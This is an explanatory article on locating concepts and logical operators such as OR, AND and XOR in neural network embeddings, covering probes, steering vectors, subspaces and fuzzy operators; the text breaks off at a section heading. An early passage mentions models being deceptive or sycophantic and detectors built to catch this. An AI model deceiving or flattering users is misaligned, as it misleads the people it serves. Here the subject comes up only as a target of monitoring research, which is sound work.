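# Finding concepts and logical operators such as OR in neural embedding spaces

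## What it means for an embedding space to contain a concept or an OR

An embedding is the list of numbers that a neural network assigns to an input, such as a word or an image. In a large language model, the list usually has thousands of numbers, and each inner layer produces its own list. Treating the numbers as coordinates makes each input a point in a space with one dimension per number. Training determines where the points fall, and a single coordinate seldom has a meaning that a person could name. But inputs that share a property, such as "is an animal", tend to lie in a systematic position relative to other inputs. Researchers call such a property a concept or a feature.

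If concepts have a place in an embedding space, logical combinations of them may have one too. For example, some geometric operation might take "is an animal" and "flies" and return "is an animal or flies". Such an operation could help explain units inside a network, because a unit may respond to two unrelated things and "A or B" is the natural description of it. Developers may also want a single detector that fires when a model is deceptive or sycophantic. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby et al., 2026) lists deception and sycophancy among the properties that researchers have found as directions inside Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024.

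Another use is search, where an engine compares embeddings to score each document's similarity to a query, and users often combine criteria. *NSFL* (2026), which proposes logical operators for already trained encoders, describes how these scores depart from Boolean logic across six encoder configurations. A document can score higher on a query that fuses A and B than it does on the weaker of A and B alone, whereas an AND on degrees of truth can't exceed the lower of the two values.

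### A picture in two dimensions

Suppose a two-dimensional embedding space contains four inputs with invented coordinates: a brick at (0, 0), a dog at (4, 3), an aeroplane at (−3, 4) and a sparrow at (1, 7). Directions in this space are arrows, here of length 1. The direction u = (0.8, 0.6) points from the brick towards the dog, and w = (−0.6, 0.8) points from the brick towards the aeroplane. Five steps along u lead from the brick to the dog, and also from the aeroplane to the sparrow. Both moves go from something that is not an animal to something that is, so u is the representation vector of "animal", meaning the direction one adds to an embedding when the concept is present. In the same way, w is the representation vector of "flies".

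We measure a concept at a point by taking the dot product of the point and a direction, which means multiplying their matching coordinates and adding the results. The dot product with u is 4 × 0.8 + 3 × 0.6 = 5 for the dog and −3 × 0.8 + 4 × 0.6 = 0 for the aeroplane. The dot product with an arrow of length 1 measures how far a point lies along that arrow. A direction used this way is called a probe vector, and the resulting number is called a concept score.

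| Input | Embedding | Score for "animal" | Score for "flies" |
|---|---|---|---|
| brick | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| dog | (4, 3) | 5 | 0 |
| aeroplane | (−3, 4) | 0 | 5 |
| sparrow | (1, 7) | 5 | 5 |

A threshold, say 2.5, turns each score into a yes or a no. The points that score above it form a half-space, which in two dimensions is everything on one side of a straight line.

A subspace is the set of all vectors you can make by scaling and adding a few chosen directions. The direction u alone gives a line through the origin, which contains the brick and the dog. Together, u and w give the whole plane. In a space of 4,000 dimensions, they would still give only a plane. Projection moves a point to the nearest point in a subspace. Projecting the sparrow onto the line of u moves it to (4, 3), where the dog is. This keeps "animal" and drops "flies". The matrix that performs a projection is called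 a projector.

In this picture one arrow serves as both the representation vector and the probe vector, but only because of the coordinates we chose. If we double the first coordinate of every point, the dog moves to (8, 3) and the aeroplane to (−6, 4). The step from the brick to the dog now runs along (1.6, 0.6), but the probe that still gives 5 for the dog and 0 for the aeroplane is (0.4, 0.6). Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, state the general rule: when an invertible matrix M changes the coordinates, a representation vector v, which is added to points, becomes Mv, while a probe vector p, which is used to read values from points, becomes the inverse transpose of M times p. The two vectors are therefore different kinds of object, even though a computer stores both as lists of the same length.

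The stretching also changes the right angle between the two concepts, and training a real language model does nothing to preserve that angle. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) explains why. The model's last step takes the dot product of the text's embedding with a vector for each possible next word, so stretching the embeddings and squeezing the word vectors to match leaves every prediction unchanged. Angles, and therefore projections, depend on the choice of inner product, the rule that defines lengths and angles. Park and colleagues choose one that makes two concepts perpendicular when they can vary independently, as a word's language and gender can.

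### The linear representation hypothesis

The linear representation hypothesis, in its simplest form, is that neural networks represent concepts as directions in embedding space. It grew out of the observation that, in word embeddings, king minus queen is roughly man minus woman, so adding the same gender vector to either male word gives roughly its female counterpart. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) expresses the hypothesis as h = c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ, where h is the embedding of an input with concepts C₁ to Cₙ, and cᵢ is the vector for Cᵢ. The sparrow embedding above fits this formula exactly, since (1, 7) = 5u + 5w.

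Researchers mean different things when they say that an embedding space contains a concept. Some mean that the differences between paired words, such as woman minus man and queen minus king, lie in a common subspace. Others mean that a linear probe can measure the concept, for instance the probability that the model's output will be French. Park and colleagues distinguish both from a third meaning, that adding a vector changes the concept without changing others, as when it switches the output from English to French. They prove that a suitable inner product connects the three meanings, but only for the last layer of a model.

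A linear feature can also have more than one dimension. Chris Olah, in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), argues that the valuable part of the linear representation hypothesis is that features combine by addition and grow stronger by scaling. A feature can do both while occupying several dimensions. In the standard example, *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) reports that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, which takes a two-dimensional subspace. A search for concepts therefore has to allow for subspaces as well as single directions.

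The strong form of the hypothesis, that every feature is a single direction, is false, given the circles, but the weaker claim that some features are directions is close to unfalsifiable. As Lee and colleagues point out, one can always say that a failed feature was not among the "some". They propose to test the hypothesis only for a stated model, layer, feature and dataset. The wording of the feature alone can change the result. When researchers used linear probes to distinguish black discs from white in a network trained on records of the board game Othello, accuracy was 62 to 75 per cent. When they distinguished "my disc" from "your disc" instead, accuracy was 99 per cent in the fourth of the seven layers. The network contained the information about the board in both cases, but along directions that matched the second description and not the first. Whether a claim about "A or B" holds can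 therefore depend on the wording of both A and B.

### Truth tables and Boolean laws

Boolean logic has two values, 1 for true and 0 for false. With A for "animal" and B for "flies", the four inputs of the picture supply all four rows of a truth table:

| Input | A | B | A OR B | A AND B | A XOR B | NOT A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| brick | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| dog | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
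| aeroplane | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| sparrow | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

OR is inclusive, so the sparrow counts. The exclusive or, XOR, leaves it out and can be built from the other operators as (A AND NOT B) OR (B AND NOT A).

Four laws matter when judging whether a geometric operation should be called AND or OR. Each law has a dual, formed by swapping AND and OR.

| Law | Form |
|---|---|
| Commutativity | A OR B = B OR A |
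| Idempotence | A OR A = A |
| De Morgan | NOT (A OR B) = (NOT A) AND (NOT B) |
| Distributivity | A AND (B OR C) = (A AND B) OR (A AND C) |

An equation of this sort holds in every Boolean algebra exactly when it holds for the values 0 and 1, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Mathematics of Boolean Algebra*, so a truth table is enough to check each law. Sets obey the same laws, with union for OR, intersection for AND and complement for NOT. The laws also define an order in which A is below B when A OR B equals B. In that order, A OR B is the narrowest concept above both A and B, called their join, and A AND B is the broadest concept below both, called their meet.

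Familiar vector operations satisfy some of these laws but not others. Vector addition is commutative but not idempotent, because v + v is 2v. In quantum logic, OR is the span of two subspaces, and the distributive law fails.

### When a map is faithful to OR

The task has two parts. One is a map from the original space, with its thousands of dimensions, to a handful of concept coordinates: it sends an embedding x to its scores on k chosen concepts, and thresholds turn the scores into k truth values. The other part is an operation that takes whatever stands for A and for B in the space, be it a vector, a subspace or a region, and returns a new object of that sort, written A ⊔ B. The map is faithful to OR if, for every input x,

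read(x, A ⊔ B) = read(x, A) OR read(x, B).

On the left side, we combine the concepts in the space and then read the result, while on the right, we read each concept separately and then look up the answer in the truth table. A map for which the two sides always agree is structure-preserving, and in algebra it is called a homomorphism. With real embeddings, the two sides rarely agree on every input, so the useful measure is how often they do.

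In the picture, the sum of the two arrows, u + w = (0.2, 1.4), gives OR when used as a probe and AND when used as a representation vector. With the sum as a probe, the brick scores 0, the dog and the aeroplane 5 each, and the sparrow 10. The threshold is again 2.5, so the answers are no, yes, yes, yes, which is correct for OR in all four cases. With the sum as a representation vector, adding five times this vector to the brick gives the sparrow, which is an animal AND flies.

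Word embeddings behave in the second way. *Revisiting Additive Compositionality* (Naito, Yokoi and colleagues, 2021) assumes that the dot product of the vectors of a word and a neighbouring word equals the logarithm of a ratio, which is how many times more often the two occur together than chance would predict. Suppose that "queen" is "royal" AND "woman", in the sense that its probability, both overall and in any context, is the product of theirs. Logarithms turn products into sums, so the vector of "queen" is the sum of the other two. This proof goes back to Allen and Hospedales. For OR, the paper adds probabilities. "Case" means a box or an instance, so its probability in a context is that of "box" plus that of "instance". Its vector is then approximately the average of theirs, weighted by how frequent each word is, as long as the words occur with their neighbours about as often as chance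 would predict.

That derivation subtracts nothing for overlap, because each occurrence of "case" has only one meaning, so it cannot distinguish OR from XOR. Averaging also works badly with thresholds. The midpoint between the dog and the aeroplane is (0.5, 3.5), which scores 2.5 on both concepts, exactly on the borderline. The average may still be a good vector for an ambiguous word, but it is a poor way to determine which inputs are animals or fly.

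Combining two concepts' lists of attributes can also fail to give an OR. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (Xiong, 2026) represents each concept by a profile of its average scores on a set of attribute directions. The profile of a join takes the larger of the two concepts' scores on each attribute, and the profile of a meet takes the smaller. Taking the larger score is a standard fuzzy operator, which extends OR to degrees of truth. But applied to the profiles of "dog" (5, 0) and "aeroplane" (0, 5), it gives (5, 5), the profile of a sparrow, which is neither a dog nor an aeroplane. Requiring every attribute of A and every attribute of B is stricter than requiring only those of A, whereas an OR should be less strict. The truth table for OR applies to one input's scores on two concepts, and applying it to two concepts' scores on a list of attributes can produce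 something much closer to an AND.

### OR that a probe can read, OR by design, and OR that the network computes

The claim that an embedding space "has" an OR can mean any of three things, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

The weakest sense is that a probe can read OR from the space. Lee and colleagues count a feature as linearly represented at a layer if some linear function of the embedding predicts it with an average error below a stated tolerance. "Animal or flies" meets this criterion in the picture because "animal" and "flies" each meet it and the probe can add their scores. The probe itself computes the OR this way, so nothing in the network needs to correspond to it.

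Someone can also design the space, or the objects in it, so that OR has a geometric form. *Controlling Recurrent Neural Networks by Conceptors* (2014) does this with conceptors, which are matrices computed from a network's recorded states. The OR of two conceptors corresponds to merging the two sets of data behind them. Many Boolean laws carry over, and they hold exactly for "hard" conceptors. A designed space may still lack a geometric form for some operators. *Query2box* (2020) trains a space for answering logical queries over a knowledge graph, a database of linked facts, and represents each query as a box that should contain its answers. The overlap of two boxes is also a box, so a box can represent AND, but their union generally isn't, so OR has no shape of its own in the space. The system can still answer queries with OR by rewriting them so that OR comes last, answering the parts separately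 and merging the results.

The strongest claim is that the network itself uses OR to compute its output. Lee and colleagues distinguish forming a representation from using it, and a probe gives evidence only about formation. Showing use requires altering the embedding and observing the corresponding change in the model's behavior. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) looks for logic gates in the connections between a model's components, on a task where the model must work out which of two people in a sentence receives something. In an AND gate, the receiving component needs all its inputs, which almost always come from components that perform different functions. OR gates, where one working input is enough, typically join components in nearby layers. These gates are evidence that a network computes OR between signals, but they don't show whether it also computes OR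 between two named concepts, such as "animal" and "flies".

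## Finding the direction or subspace of a named concept

We chose the directions in the two-dimensional picture, but in a trained network we have to find them, usually from examples that have the concept and examples that lack it. Kim and colleagues introduced the standard method in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017). To find "striped", an analyst runs photos of striped objects and a set of random photos through the network and records the activations at one layer. The analyst then trains a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations with a flat boundary, called a hyperplane. The concept activation vector is a probe vector perpendicular to this boundary, pointing towards the striped side.

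Later methods keep the same steps: collect examples, choose a layer and a position, estimate a direction, set a threshold, and check the result on new data.

### Examples, layer and position

The negative examples define the concept as much as the positive ones do. Contrasting sentences about dogs with sentences about bricks gives a direction for "animal", but it may equally be a direction for "alive" or "can move". Good negatives therefore match the positives in everything except the concept. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) notes that the direction also depends on which negatives are randomly drawn and on randomness in the classifier's training. Repeating the estimate with several sets of negatives shows how much the direction varies.

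Even carefully matched examples may not separate two concepts. In *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025) looked for separate directions for "this argument is valid" and "this statement is plausible". They built 1,280 syllogisms covering all 64 syllogism types, with both plausible and implausible conclusions. In two Qwen models, the two directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.53 to 0.64, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. The validity direction's similarity to directions for unrelated concepts, such as whether a request is harmless, was between −0.17 and 0.13.

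The two concepts seem to lie close together in these models, though part of this overlap could come from the labels. Bertolazzi and colleagues sorted the examples by each model's own answers, and the models tended to call an argument valid when its conclusion was plausible. But the overlap remained when the models reasoned step by step before answering, even though this bias then nearly vanished.

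Analysts usually try several layers. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, looked for truthfulness, sentiment and "the model doesn't know the answer" at ten depths in three language models. They could read the concepts from a layer slightly before the middle almost as well as from the best layer. But a direction from one layer may not work in another. *Explaining Explainability* (2024) describes cases where no two vectors in different layers have the same effect when added.

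A language model also produces a separate embedding for each token (a word or piece of a word). Researchers often use the last token's embedding, because in most language models it is the only one that can depend on the whole text. Sadeghi and Becker found that using the last token separated the labels better than taking the highest score over all tokens. For a concept tied to one word, the best token to use can change from layer to layer. Given "Two days from Monday is", a model represents the weekday at the token "Monday" in early layers and copies it to the last token in later layers, which are layers 15 to 17 according to Engels and colleagues in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*.

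### Three ways to estimate a direction

Let μ₁ be the average embedding of the positive examples and μ₀ the average embedding of the negative ones. The simplest estimate is the difference in means:

d = μ₁ − μ₀

Logistic regression models the probability that an input x has the concept:

P(concept | x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w·x + b)))

Training finds the direction w and the constant b that make the correct labels as probable as possible, usually with a penalty that keeps w short.

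The regularised linear discriminant corrects the difference in means for the spread of the data:

w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹ (μ₁ − μ₀)

Here Σ is the within-class covariance matrix, which measures how widely embeddings scatter around the average of their class. I is the identity matrix, and λ is a positive number the analyst chooses.

Suppose the negatives have average (0, 0) and the positives (2, 2), and that both classes have variance 4 along the first coordinate and 1 along the second, with no correlation. The difference in means, (2, 2), gives the coordinates equal weight. The discriminant with λ = 0 divides each coordinate by its variance and gives (0.5, 2), which puts most of the weight on the less noisy coordinate. The average scores of the two classes are 1.8 standard deviations apart along the difference in means and 2.2 apart along the discriminant.

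In practice λ can't be zero, because there are thousands of dimensions and fewer examples than dimensions, so Σ has no inverse. A very large λ makes Σ negligible and gives the difference in means, so the two methods are ends of one range. Sadeghi and Becker tested 13 values of λ and the difference in means. They measured reading by the AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly drawn example with the concept scores higher than one without it. For truthfulness and sentiment, the AUROC peaked at 0.96 to 0.98 when λ was close to the average variance per dimension, while the difference in means reached only 0.60 to 0.89.

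Steering means adding the direction to an embedding to change the model's behavior. The best directions for steering lay closer to the difference in means. For truthfulness, the best probe shifted the model's answers only 21 to 64 per cent as much as the difference in means did when both disturbed unrelated text equally. For sentiment, the best probe steered about as well as the difference in means.

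The discriminant is a good default for reading a concept. If both classes are normally distributed with the same covariance, no other score separates them better. Logistic regression returns a probability and doesn't assume a shape for the classes, so it is preferable when their covariances differ and examples are plentiful. When examples are few, a hyperplane can often separate the training set perfectly. Logistic regression with a weak penalty then converges to the boundary with the widest margin, which depends only on the few examples nearest to it. The difference in means needs only two averages, so it suits small samples. It is also the better choice for a direction one intends to add.

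In *Identifying Linear Relational Concepts in Large Language Models*, Chanin, Hunter and Camburu (2024) fit a linear map from subjects to objects, such as from cities to their countries, and then invert it to get a direction for a concept such as "located in France". They report that these directions classify better than standard probes.

### Threshold and held-out data

*Concept activation vectors* (2025) turns scores into a yes or a no by modeling each class's scores as a bell curve and placing the threshold where the two curves cross between their averages. If the curves are equally wide, the threshold is midway between the averages. In the example above, the discriminant (0.5, 2) gives average scores of 0 and 5, so the threshold is 2.5.

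This threshold gives the fewest errors only if half of all inputs have the concept. If the share is π, the best threshold is the midpoint plus ln((1 − π)/π). For a concept present in one input in ten, the best threshold rises from 2.5 to about 4.7. Analysts often train on equal numbers of positives and negatives, and a threshold from such a set will produce too many false alarms on ordinary text.

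Rare concepts also make accuracy a poor measure, as *α-TCAV* (2026) warns. If one input in a hundred contains the concept, a detector that always outputs "no" is 99 per cent accurate. AUROC avoids this problem, but it doesn't depend on the threshold, so a probe with an excellent AUROC can still give wrong yes-or-no answers if its threshold is badly chosen.

The final check needs examples that were not used to choose the direction, the layer, λ or the threshold. *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models* (Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater, 2026) uses three separate sets: one to estimate a concept's subspace, one to train the classifier that tests it, and one for the final score. The separation matters for LEACE, a method that erases a concept from embeddings. If the test classifier trains on the data that LEACE used, it provably detects nothing left of the concept, but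 on new data it does detect something.

Testing a concept's subspace on new sentences may not be enough to show that it generalizes. In a speech model, none of the estimators that Naowarat and colleagues compared could confine speaker identity to a subspace when the test set contained unseen speakers. For "animal", the equivalent precaution would be to hold out whole species from the data used to find the subspace.

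### Why the probe differs from the representation vector

Suppose two concepts have the representation vectors (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), and an input's embedding is the sum of the vectors of the concepts it has. Both vectors have length 1, but they aren't perpendicular. An input with only the second concept has the embedding (0.6, 0.8), whose dot product with (1, 0) is 0.6. If we used a threshold of 0.5 to detect the first concept, we would wrongly conclude that the input has it.

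The probes (1, −0.75) and (0, 1.25) avoid the error. The first gives 0.6 − 0.6 = 0 on this input, and the second gives 0.8 × 1.25 = 1.

| Concepts present | Embedding | Scores with representation vectors | Scores with probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither | (0, 0) | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |
| first only | (1, 0) | 1 and 0.6 | 1 and 0 |
| second only | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.6 and 1 | 0 and 1 |
| both | (1.6, 0.8) | 1.6 and 1.6 | 1 and 1 |

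Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, give the general rule. If aⱼ is the representation vector of concept j, zⱼ is the strength of that concept in the input, and bᵢ is the probe for concept i, then the score for concept i is

z₁(bᵢ·a₁) + z₂(bᵢ·a₂) + … + zₘ(bᵢ·aₘ)

Every term except the i-th is interference from another concept. A good probe is therefore nearly perpendicular to the other concepts' representation vectors, but these vectors need not be perpendicular to one another. Garg and colleagues construct a case where all the representation vectors point in almost the same direction and each is almost perpendicular to its own probe, yet every score is nearly correct. This requires long vectors, because if all the vectors have length close to 1, each probe must nearly coincide with its representation vector.

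Longer probes magnify noise. Both probes in the table have length 1.25, so random noise in the embedding produces a quarter more noise in their scores than in the scores of a probe of length 1. When there are more concepts than dimensions, no set of probes can cancel all the interference.

The same example shows why steering and reading favour different estimates. If the four inputs in the table are equally common, the difference in means for the first concept is its representation vector, (1, 0). The scatter within each class runs along (0.6, 0.8), because only the second concept varies there. With a very small λ, the discriminant removes that direction and becomes (0.8, −0.6), the first concept's probe scaled to length 1. So the difference in means estimates the representation vector, and the discriminant estimates the probe. But the difference in means relies on balanced data. If the examples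 include only "neither" and "both", it is (1.6, 0.8), a mixture of the two concepts.

The reverse confusion, adding a probe to an embedding, also causes errors. Adding the first probe, (1, −0.75), lowers the score for the second concept by 0.94, although that concept should not change. Park, Nief and colleagues (2026) call this a type mismatch in *The Information Geometry of Softmax*. When they added a probe to Gemma-3-4B's final embedding to turn a verb into its third-person form, some of the probability went to unrelated words such as "to".

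### The causal inner product

Sometimes an analyst has a probe and needs the representation vector, or the reverse. In the two-concept example, one matrix converts between them:

M = [1, −0.75; −0.75, 2.125]

The semicolon separates the rows. Multiplying (1, 0) by M gives (1, −0.75), and multiplying (0.6, 0.8) by M gives (0, 1.25), so M turns each representation vector into its probe. M also defines a new inner product, x·(My), under which the two representation vectors are perpendicular. The causal inner product of Park and colleagues does the same for a language model's final layer. It supplies both the angles that training does not determine and a way to convert between vectors for reading a concept and vectors for adding it.

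We could calculate M because we knew every representation vector. For a real model that would take thousands of concepts, so Park and colleagues estimate the matrix from the vocabulary. They assume that for a word drawn at random from the vocabulary, one concept says little about another that can vary independently. Knowing that a word is French, for instance, says little about whether it refers to a man or a woman. The inner product of two directions u and v in the space of output-word vectors is then

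⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ v

where Cov(γ) is the covariance matrix of the vectors of all the words in the vocabulary.

The method starts from pairs of words that differ only in the concept, such as "king" and "queen". The model's last step takes the dot product of the text embedding with each word's vector, so the average difference between the paired words' vectors can serve as a probe for the concept in text embeddings. Multiplying this probe by Cov(γ)⁻¹, the inverse covariance of the word vectors, gives the vector to add to a text embedding to change the concept. In LLaMA-2, adding the male-to-female vector to the embedding of "Long live the" made "queen" the most likely next word instead of "king". The word pairs shared a common direction for 26 of the 27 concepts tested, all except the relation between a thing and its parts.

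The assumption determines the matrix except for one free number per dimension, and Park and colleagues use the simplest choice. The ordinary inner product also made many independent concepts nearly perpendicular, though less consistently.

A follow-up by Park, Nief and colleagues, three of whom also wrote the original paper, raises a more serious objection. The original tests tracked the ratio of the probabilities of two words, such as "king" and "King". That ratio can stay constant while both words lose probability to a third. The newer method replaces the fixed covariance matrix with one weighted by the model's current predictions, so the conversion changes as the embedding moves. It preserved unrelated predictions better than plain addition did in Gemma-3-4B and an image-and-text model.

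If the right conversion depends on the embedding, no single inner product can be correct everywhere. The follow-up also shows what this means for logical operators: averaging two embeddings can resemble AND, while averaging their predictions can resemble OR. Halfway between the embeddings of "a black dog" and "a white dog", the image-and-text model favours a picture of a black-and-white dog. Averaging the two sets of predictions instead keeps the pictures that fit either description.

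### When one direction is not enough

A single direction can't capture the circle of weekdays, because Sunday is next to Monday but a line puts the first and last days farthest apart. To find the circle, Engels and colleagues used principal component analysis (PCA) to reduce the embeddings to the five directions of greatest variance. They then fitted a linear map from the five resulting coordinates to the point (cos(2πα/7), sin(2πα/7)), where α is the number of the day.

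A two-dimensional pattern may be two separate concepts. Engels and colleagues call a feature reducible if some rotation and shift splits it into parts that vary independently, like latitude and longitude, or into parts that never occur together, like breeds of dog. They measure the first property by the smallest mutual information between the two axes over all rotations, which is how much knowing one value helps predict the other. For the second, they find the thin band that contains the largest share of the points. The circle of days is less reducible than typical features on both measures.

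The circle also limits which ORs a threshold can express. A straight cut through a circle separates one unbroken arc from the rest. It can pick out "Saturday or Sunday", but not "Monday or Thursday", because any arc that contains both also contains other days.

Other concepts, such as "animal", have many values with no order, such as dog and sparrow. A common way to find a subspace for such a concept is to average the embeddings for each value, then keep the main directions among the differences between these averages. In *MAxBench*, Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues (2026) compared ten methods on six concepts and four models. They drew random points from each recovered shape, moved the model's activations towards those points, and checked whether the generated text was about the concept and covered its variety.

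Affine subspaces did better than single directions or subspaces through the origin. An affine subspace is a subspace shifted by a fixed vector, here the average embedding of the positive examples. Most of the advantage came from the shift, so the average location of the examples mattered more than exactly how they vary. No method consistently beat asking for the concept in the prompt.

### Choosing the number of dimensions

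For a concept with K values, this method can find at most K − 1 directions, because K averages have at most K − 1 independent differences. Some of those directions may be noise. *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (2026), which studies arithmetic in language models, confirms a direction only if it passes two tests. The first repeats the estimate on 1,000 random shuffles of the labels to check whether the direction separates the real classes better than chance. The second measures accuracy on held-out parts of the data and picks the smallest number of dimensions whose accuracy is within one standard error of the best (the one-standard-error rule).

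Keeping the directions with the most variance is a less reliable shortcut. In the weekday features that Engels and colleagues extracted from GPT-2, the direction of greatest variance reflected the overall strength of the feature. The circle of weekdays usually appeared in the second and third directions, so keeping only the top two would have lost it.

It also helps to test what lies outside the subspace. Naowarat and colleagues define retention as a classifier's accuracy inside the subspace and leakage as its accuracy on what remains after the subspace is removed. High leakage can mean that the subspace has too few dimensions or that the network stores the concept more than once. For gender in the language model BERT, subspaces from logistic regression and from LEACE both retained all the information that a linear classifier could find, but much of that information was also present outside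 the logistic regression subspace and almost none outside the LEACE subspace. A concept can therefore have several good subspaces, and a conclusion about how two concepts' subspaces relate may depend on the method used to estimate them.

### Finding directions and subspaces without labels

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites each embedding x as a sum of a few features from a large learned list. It computes the feature strengths f = ReLU(Ex + b), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and rebuilds the embedding as Df. Training minimises the error between x and Df, plus a penalty for each active feature. The rows of the encoder E act as probe vectors and the columns of the decoder D as representation vectors. Garg and colleagues point out that a feature's probe vector and representation vector may differ, so neither set has to be the "true" one.

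An autoencoder's features come without names, so finding a named concept still requires labelled examples. Appapogu and colleagues correlated each feature's activity with the presence of the concept and kept the most correlated features. A feature with several dimensions tends to appear as many decoder columns that point in similar directions. Engels and colleagues grouped the columns of a GPT-2 autoencoder by similarity and ranked 1,000 groups by how irreducible they were. The group for weekdays ranked 9th, years 15th and months 28th.

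Huang and Hahn (2025), in *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, look for whole subspaces directly. They assume that a network stores variables such as "the previous word", each of which takes one value at a time, and that different variables occupy perpendicular subspaces. Within the right subspace, activations gather along a few lines, so each has a close neighbour. In a subspace that mixes two variables, the many combinations of values spread the activations out. The method rotates the space, splits the coordinates into blocks, and adjusts the rotation to minimise the average distance from each activation to its nearest neighbour within each block.

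Merging blocks during training determines each subspace's number of dimensions. Training starts with small blocks of equal size and joins two whenever their mutual information stays above a threshold. In GPT-2 Small, this produced separate subspaces for the current word, the previous word, the position in the text and the topic.

Huang and Hahn also took five pieces of information that GPT-2 is known to use and measured how strongly the effect of changing each one was concentrated in a single subspace. On a scale from 0 (evenly spread) to 1 (fully concentrated), their method averaged 0.71, groups of sparse-autoencoder features 0.56, and the better of two PCA versions 0.38.

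The method is less suited to a narrow concept such as "is an animal". The smallest blocks had 32 dimensions, and Huang and Hahn expect variables with few possible values, such as sentiment, to occupy much smaller subspaces. An analyst would still need labelled examples to find the concept's direction inside a block.

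## Computing OR, AND and XOR from concept scores

An analyst who has a probe for each of two concepts can combine them most simply by doing arithmetic on their scores. Suppose the analyst rescales each score so that inputs without the concept score about 0 and inputs with it score about 1. If a is the score for "animal" and b is the score for "flies", the point (a, b) for each input lies near one corner of a square.

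| Input | a | b | a + b | Above 0.5? (OR) | Above 1.5? (AND) | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| brick | 0 | 0 | 0 | no | no | no |
| dog | 1 | 0 | 1 | yes | no | yes |
| aeroplane | 0 | 1 | 1 | yes | no | yes |
| sparrow | 1 | 1 | 2 | yes | yes | no |

As in the two-dimensional picture, thresholding the sum of the scores at 0.5 gives OR, and raising the threshold to 1.5 gives AND. Each threshold is a straight line across the square. The first line separates the brick's corner from the other three, and the second separates the sparrow's. The sum of two linear probes is also a linear probe, so if a space represents two concepts linearly, adding their probes gives a linear probe for OR or AND, depending on the threshold.

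Unlike OR and AND, XOR cannot be computed by a rule of the form w₁a + w₂b > t. Such a rule would have to reject the brick, which scores 0, so t must be at least 0. It would also have to accept the dog and the aeroplane, which score w₁ and w₂, so each weight must be above t. Their sum is then above 2t, which is at least t. But that sum is the sparrow's score, so the rule also accepts the sparrow, which XOR excludes. Of the 16 possible truth tables for two concepts, only XOR and its negation cannot be computed by a rule of this form.

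### Fuzzy operators

Real scores often fall between 0 and 1. If an input scores 0.3 on both concepts, neither concept passes a threshold of 0.5, but their sum is 0.6, so the linear rule returns true for OR. Fuzzy operators handle such cases by treating each score as a degree of truth and returning another degree of truth. In all the common versions, NOT a is 1 − a. The linear rule becomes a fuzzy operator if we clip its result to between 0 and 1.

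| Rule | OR | AND | OR of 0.3 and 0.3 | OR of 0.6 and 0.7 | AND of 0.6 and 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max and min | max(a, b) | min(a, b) | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Probabilistic sum and product | a + b − ab | ab | 0.51 | 0.88 | 0.42 |
| Capped linear rule | min(1, a + b) | max(0, a + b − 1) | 0.6 | 1 | 0.3 |

The three rules agree at the corners of the square and differ only inside it. If the scores are probabilities, the right choice depends on how the concepts overlap. The probability of "A or B" is a + b minus the probability of both. When one concept contains the other, as "animal" contains "dog", this equals the larger of the two probabilities, so the max is exact. The probabilistic sum is exact for independent concepts, and the plain sum is exact for concepts that never occur together.

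The rules also differ in which Boolean laws they satisfy. All three satisfy De Morgan's laws, but only max and min satisfy idempotence and distributivity. Under the probabilistic sum, an input that scores 0.6 for "animal" scores 0.84 for "animal or animal". Max and min violate other laws. For example, "animal or not animal" should always be fully true, but max gives 0.6 for the same input.

No single linear probe can compute a max, but a network can with one extra ReLU unit, because max(a, b) = a + ReLU(b − a). Search engines can apply the same operators to similarity scores.

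### OR over many concepts

The choice of rule hardly matters with two concepts and little noise, but it matters a great deal with many concepts, because summing the scores also adds up their noise.

If 25 concept scores each carry independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, then on an input with none of the concepts, every score is close to 0 and any one score would have to be off by five standard deviations to reach a threshold of 0.5. The noise in the sum of the scores has a standard deviation of 0.1 × √25 = 0.5, which puts the threshold only one standard deviation away. An OR computed from the sum therefore fires wrongly on about 16 per cent of these inputs. An OR computed from the maximum fires wrongly only if at least one score passes 0.5 by itself, which happens on about 7 inputs in a million.

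| Number of concepts | False alarms with the sum | False alarms with the max |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.02% | 0.6 in a million |
| 5 | 1.3% | 1.4 in a million |
| 25 | 16% | 7 in a million |
| 100 | 31% | 29 in a million |

Changing the threshold doesn't make the sum accurate. A threshold of 1 cuts false alarms on 25 concepts to 2.3 per cent, but the rule then misses half of the inputs that have exactly one of the concepts.

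The probabilistic sum also does badly here. It fires wrongly on about 13 per cent of the all-false inputs if we let scores go below 0. This rises to about 88 per cent if we first raise negative scores to 0, since a degree of truth can't be negative. The increase occurs because negative errors no longer cancel positive ones.

The max also makes errors when the scores are noisy. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.25, at least one of 25 scores will often pass 0.5 by chance, and the max gives a false alarm on 44 per cent of inputs where every concept is false, compared with 34 per cent for the sum. Raising the threshold for the max to 0.7 cuts this to about 6 per cent, but the max then misses about 11 per cent of inputs with one true concept. An OR over many concepts therefore needs a nonlinear rule and a threshold chosen for the number of concepts.

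### XOR probes in LLaMA-2-13B

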